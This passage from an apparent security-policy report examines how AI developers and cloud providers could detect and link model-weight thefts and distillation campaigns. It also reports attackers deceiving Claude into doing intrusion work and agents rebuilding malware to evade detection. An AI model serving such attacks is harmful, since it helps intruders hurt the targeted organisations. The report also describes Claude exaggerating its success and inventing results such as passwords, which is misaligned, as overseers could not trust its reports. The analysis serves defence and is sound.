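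These records could connect thefts if, for example, the same outside address logged in to accounts at two developers, or both sent large transfers to storage rented by one customer. A second compromise of LiteLLM, in October 2026, suggests how quickly such evidence can appear. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the package's release, the unidentified attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

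Each of those tests would have looked like a small oddity to the customer whose credentials the attacker had stolen, but Amazon could see them together. The attacker seems to have wanted to use models through other people's accounts rather than copy weights, but a provider could search in much the same way for intruders looking for weight files.

Comparing evidence across developers is especially effective when an attacker has stolen a provider's key, because one victim's finding can reveal all the other victims. If better logs raised each of five developers' yearly chance of noticing from 5 to 25 percent, the chance that at least one of the other four would reveal a compromise that a developer had missed would rise from 19 to 68 percent.

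However, developers may spread their work over several clouds. Suppose there are five providers and each developer stores its weights with two of them, chosen at random. Two developers would share at least one provider 70 percent of the time. But if an intruder broke into each developer through one of its two clouds, also chosen at random, both break-ins would happen at the same provider only 20 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent of cases, providers would have to compare evidence to connect the break-ins.

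### Routes that avoid a shared supplier

If a state breaks into each developer by a separate route, Mercor, Mixpanel and package maintainers will have no evidence of the attacks to find. If a fifth of weight thefts went through a shared supplier and suppliers detected half of those, their evidence would reveal 10 percent of all thefts, or at most 20 percent with perfect detection.

Those shares are invented, and a careful state could deliberately lower the first share, since tampering with a widely used package carries the same risk of discovery as the SolarWinds backdoor. The first LiteLLM compromise lasted 40 minutes and the second about two hours. That is enough time to steal passwords but not normally enough to find and copy weights. The state would still need to return to each developer using the stolen passwords it chose, and it could do so from a separate server each time.

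Rented computing is harder to avoid. If the weights are in the cloud and the thief copies them over the network, the provider may be able to record the transfer, however the thief got in. But an insider would log in with a valid account, probably from the usual place, and might have good reasons to read the weight files every day. The provider could notice if the data went to an unusual destination, but if the insider first copied the files to a company machine and then to a disk, the provider's records might show nothing unusual. If insiders at two different developers did this, a provider would have even less evidence to connect the thefts.

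### When the provider is also a competitor

Google builds frontier models and also rents computing to Anthropic. It can still compare tenants, and it can also compare an intruder in a customer's account with intruders in its own network. It has a strong reason to do so, because a group that wants Anthropic's weights may also want Google's.

Anthropic has an equally strong reason to limit what Google's staff can examine. Activity logs could show when a rival starts a large training run, how many chips it uses and when the run ends. A customer might accept automated searches for known attackers but refuse to let analysts browse its records. The analysts might then miss a tailored operation, because nobody yet has an indicator to search for.

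Competition has not stopped Google from publishing evidence about attackers. It attributed the attack on the Axios library, and its subsidiary Wiz analysed the October compromise of LiteLLM. After Microsoft disclosed the Storm-0558 intrusion, Google linked the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. But others were responsible for the failures in those cases. Google would find it more awkward to tell Anthropic that a flaw in Google's own cloud had let a thief reach Claude's weights.

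Microsoft's conduct in 2023 gives some reason for concern, even though none of the victims was a direct rival. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it could confirm more about the intrusion. In September 2023, Microsoft also published a probable explanation for the theft of the key. It realised soon afterwards that it lacked evidence for this explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024.

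A provider that wants to help investigators may not be allowed to share what it knows about victims. Microsoft's contracts and the law limited what it could tell the US government about victims without their consent, and it did not give the FBI a list of affected accounts until 10 July, more than three weeks after the State Department's warning. Microsoft also warned victims directly, but Congressman Don Bacon thought its email looked fraudulent, and other victims ignored theirs as possible spam.

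A provider could send the same indicators to each affected developer without naming the others. Each could then search its own systems, but none would know that the attacker had also targeted its competitors. Developers could agree in their cloud contracts, before any attack, that the provider may tell a named contact at an outside body when the same indicators are found at more than one developer.

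## What AI developers see as service operators: distillation and misuse

Like cloud providers, AI developers keep records of what strangers do on their services. Those records led to the clearest case so far of a few AI developers finding the same actors, which were Chinese AI companies that wanted the answers of American models. The companies could collect those answers without access to the weights.

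### Copying answers and copying weights

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes such authorised uses from adversarial distillation, which can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. The Forum is a non-profit whose members include most of the leading American AI developers.

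Distillers use answers from the developer's own servers to train a different and usually weaker model, so they don't have to break in. They still need chips and staff for the training, whereas someone who copies the weights can run the developer's model at once. Google notes that distillation does not threaten the confidentiality or integrity of an AI service. A distillation campaign is therefore evidence that someone wants a developer's capabilities, but not of a break-in or a theft of weights.

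### How Anthropic identified three companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

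A single request could look harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning. The pattern became clear when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, traits of their servers and request metadata (the technical details sent with each request). DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

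In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This cross-victim correlation seems to have confirmed what Anthropic's own records suggested, rather than revealed a campaign it had missed. Anthropic did not name the partners or publish the addresses, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusation, since it competes with the three companies and supports export controls on chips.

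Other developers' accounts overlap with Anthropic's. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee, also in February, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models. Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI later accused Moonshot too, seven months after Anthropic did.

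### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming six companies that had distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies, five of them also on the agencies' list.

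| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | American models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Claude, Gemini |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Claude, GPT |
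| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Claude, GPT |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Claude, GPT |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Company not named |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | Company not named |

All six companies on the agencies' list had used models from at least two American developers, so in each case at least two developers could have had evidence to compare. The agencies said the companies spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection at any single point. They advised model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators (which offer many models through one service) to correlate what they see. According to CyberInsider's summary, the activity might otherwise look like isolated abuse.

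The two September lists are not independent, because Anthropic shares evidence with the authorities. The advisory also dates DeepSeek's distillation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, which cannot be right because those models came out in August and September 2025.

The agencies probably had sources besides the developers' logs. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own machines without OpenAI seeing it. Public documents may have been another source. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. A state that had stolen weights would probably not leave such a public record.

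Zhipu's campaign is the best example of one developer's records revealing an attack on another. Zhipu wanted to improve its models' hacking skills, so it collected answers from the top model of another American developer and had Claude grade them. Anthropic could therefore see in its own logs part of a campaign against a competitor. Anthropic did not say whether the competitor already knew.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

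The developers already had a private channel for this kind of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation.

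The agreement covers flaws in models, dangerous capabilities and threats. Threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models. Members may share technical indicators and information about suspected actors and attack methods, and may use what they receive to develop indicators of compromise and attacker profiles. As written, the agreement covers intrusions as well as distillation, and it would clearly cover an intruder who used an administrator's password to open the weight files.

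The agreement less clearly covers a fake recruiter who writes to a researcher, or a thief who breaks into a data contractor, because neither has yet tried to reach a model. A cautious lawyer might advise against sharing such evidence. But developers would probably gain most from comparing evidence of this kind, so members should state explicitly that the agreement covers it.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The Forum says this has led to concrete security improvements, but it has not published the number of indicators shared or described an intrusion that one member found with another's help. Members might keep such a discovery secret, so the lack of a published case is weak evidence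 that none has happened.

The Forum's membership is useful because it includes three large cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. SpaceX's xAI is not a member, although the agencies found that two of the six Chinese companies had distilled its model, Grok. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

Competition law is another obstacle to sharing evidence. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026) explains that US authorities said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, except when the information could reveal business details or affect prices. Evidence of distillation may include large amounts of customer data, so companies are cautious. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance,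 and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring such cooperation. A file hash or a server's address reveals nothing about prices, so developers should find it easier to share evidence of an intrusion than evidence of distillation.

The government could also pass evidence between companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo from April. According to ASIS International, the White House promised in the memo to share information about foreign distillation with American AI companies. FDD noted that a proposed government-led centre for sharing information about threats to AI had no timeline as of February.

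### Why a few developers were enough

Distillers need a great many answers from a model, and collecting them leaves a lot of evidence. Suppose each fraudulent account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a link to the company behind it. With 24,000 accounts, investigators could expect about 24 links, and the chance of finding none would be almost zero. If a spy broke into five developers and each intrusion had the same one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance of finding any link would be about 0.5 percent. Real accounts are not independent, because one careful proxy service may run thousands of them, but there are so many more accounts than intrusions that investigators would still find links to distillers much more easily than links to the spy.

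Distillers can't easily hide by sending fewer requests from each account. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is one every 100 seconds, day and night. To stay below 50 requests a day per account, it would have needed about 60,000 accounts, each requiring its own email address and means of payment and adding another chance to make a mistake.

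The companies also reused proxies. Through a shell company, MiniMax set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If either developer identified the service, the other could search for its accounts. But like ShadowPad, a shared proxy is poor evidence of who is using it. Some accounts in the second of Alibaba's two main pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

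A distiller loses little by getting caught. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other pool. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, an account is a cheap resource that its owner can lose without much harm, so distillers have little reason to pay for tailored infrastructure. A spy who had spent a year getting into a developer's network would be far more careful.

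Even distillers can avoid some of the developers' checks. Data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it didn't need its own accounts to get them. But SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work, a mistake that a more careful buyer could avoid.

### How far this applies to stolen weights

Most of these advantages disappear when someone copies weights. An intruder may need only one stolen login, has no reason to use a proxy shared with other companies, and can stop after one complete copy. Copying two terabytes can involve thousands of transfers, but they all happen at one developer, which improves that developer's chance of noticing and leaves the others with nothing to compare. The success against distillation therefore doesn't justify raising the theory section's estimate of a 1 percent yearly chance that four other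 developers would expose a tailored intrusion.

Distillers' IP addresses might occasionally help reveal weight theft. If someone logged in to a developer's internal systems from an address that had also carried distillation traffic, the developer should investigate. But many ordinary customers use the same proxies, and the people stealing weights may have no connection to the distillers. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes China's leaders as tacitly encouraging distillation but not directing it. An intelligence service stealing weights would probably use its own staff and servers.

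The working relationships between developers are more useful than the addresses. Security staff who have exchanged evidence about Moonshot know whom to call about an intruder, and their lawyers have already approved a way to share evidence.

Better defences against distillation could also make weight theft more attractive. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. A state that cannot query a model through a public service has more reason to break in and steal its weights. It would then be switching from distillation, which leaves evidence at several developers, to theft, which may leave evidence only at the developer it robs.

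### Attackers who use the developers' models

AI developers can also catch spies who use their models to attack other organisations. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts belonging to SweetSpecter, though only after a tip. The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations as appropriate.

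The victims would have struggled to connect these attacks by themselves. The group relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, which would score very low under Berninger's method. It also divided its work into small tasks that each seemed legitimate, and told Claude that it was testing companies' defences. Anthropic could see the tasks together and knew which organisations they concerned.

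Claude also wrote detailed notes on the systems it found, the passwords it collected and the data it extracted. If an attacker used a hosted model to steal weights, investigators could learn what had happened from such notes, even if the attacker had deleted the victim's logs. But Claude often exaggerated its success and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so investigators would still need to check its account against whatever evidence the victim still had.

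This method does not require many victims. If the group had used Claude against only five AI developers, Anthropic could have seen all five targets. The victim may even be a competitor of the company with the evidence, as when Hacktron's researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI. The number of suspicious accounts also seems manageable. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, about 16 a week.

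Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's findings were consistent with public reporting that linked the group to APT29, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and which attacked vaccine researchers in 2020. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. This is more direct evidence than the break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI that AI makes malware easier to tailor. But if attackers rebuild their malware with a hosted model, the model's developer may have a record of the changes.

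Attackers can divide their work between AI services. If they assigned each of five targets to one of three services, at least one service's operator would see two targets. If they used a different service for each stage of an attack, each operator might see only harmless-looking fragments. A Chinese app studio split a dating scam similarly, using Claude for conversations and other companies' models for short replies and images. Anthropic gave the other developers the relevant details and worked with them to disrupt the scam. This is the clearest public example of AI developers acting together on one developer's evidence, though it involved fraud, not espionage.

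### Attacks that AI developers cannot see

An AI developer's records can also point to the wrong person. Criminals suspected of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations through Claude. In another case, a single account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Someone investigating a theft of weights could mistake a company whose key was stolen for the thief, or a reseller's customers for one actor.

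Anthropic also acknowledged that it can see only how people use Claude. In the 2025 espionage case, the attackers apparently handed their access to other teams after the first intrusions. If those teams worked without Claude, Anthropic could not have followed their actions. Likewise, a thief who used Claude to break into an AI developer could later copy the weights with ordinary tools, and Anthropic would not see it.

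Open-weight models are a bigger problem because a state can download one and run it on its own computers, where no AI company has logs to search. Kimi K3 is open-weight and close to the best American models, so a state can work in secret without settling for a much weaker model. According to the September advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. State hackers can therefore benefit from Claude's abilities without Anthropic seeing anything they do. A state that had already stolen a frontier model's weights could run the original model the same way and use it to prepare its next theft.
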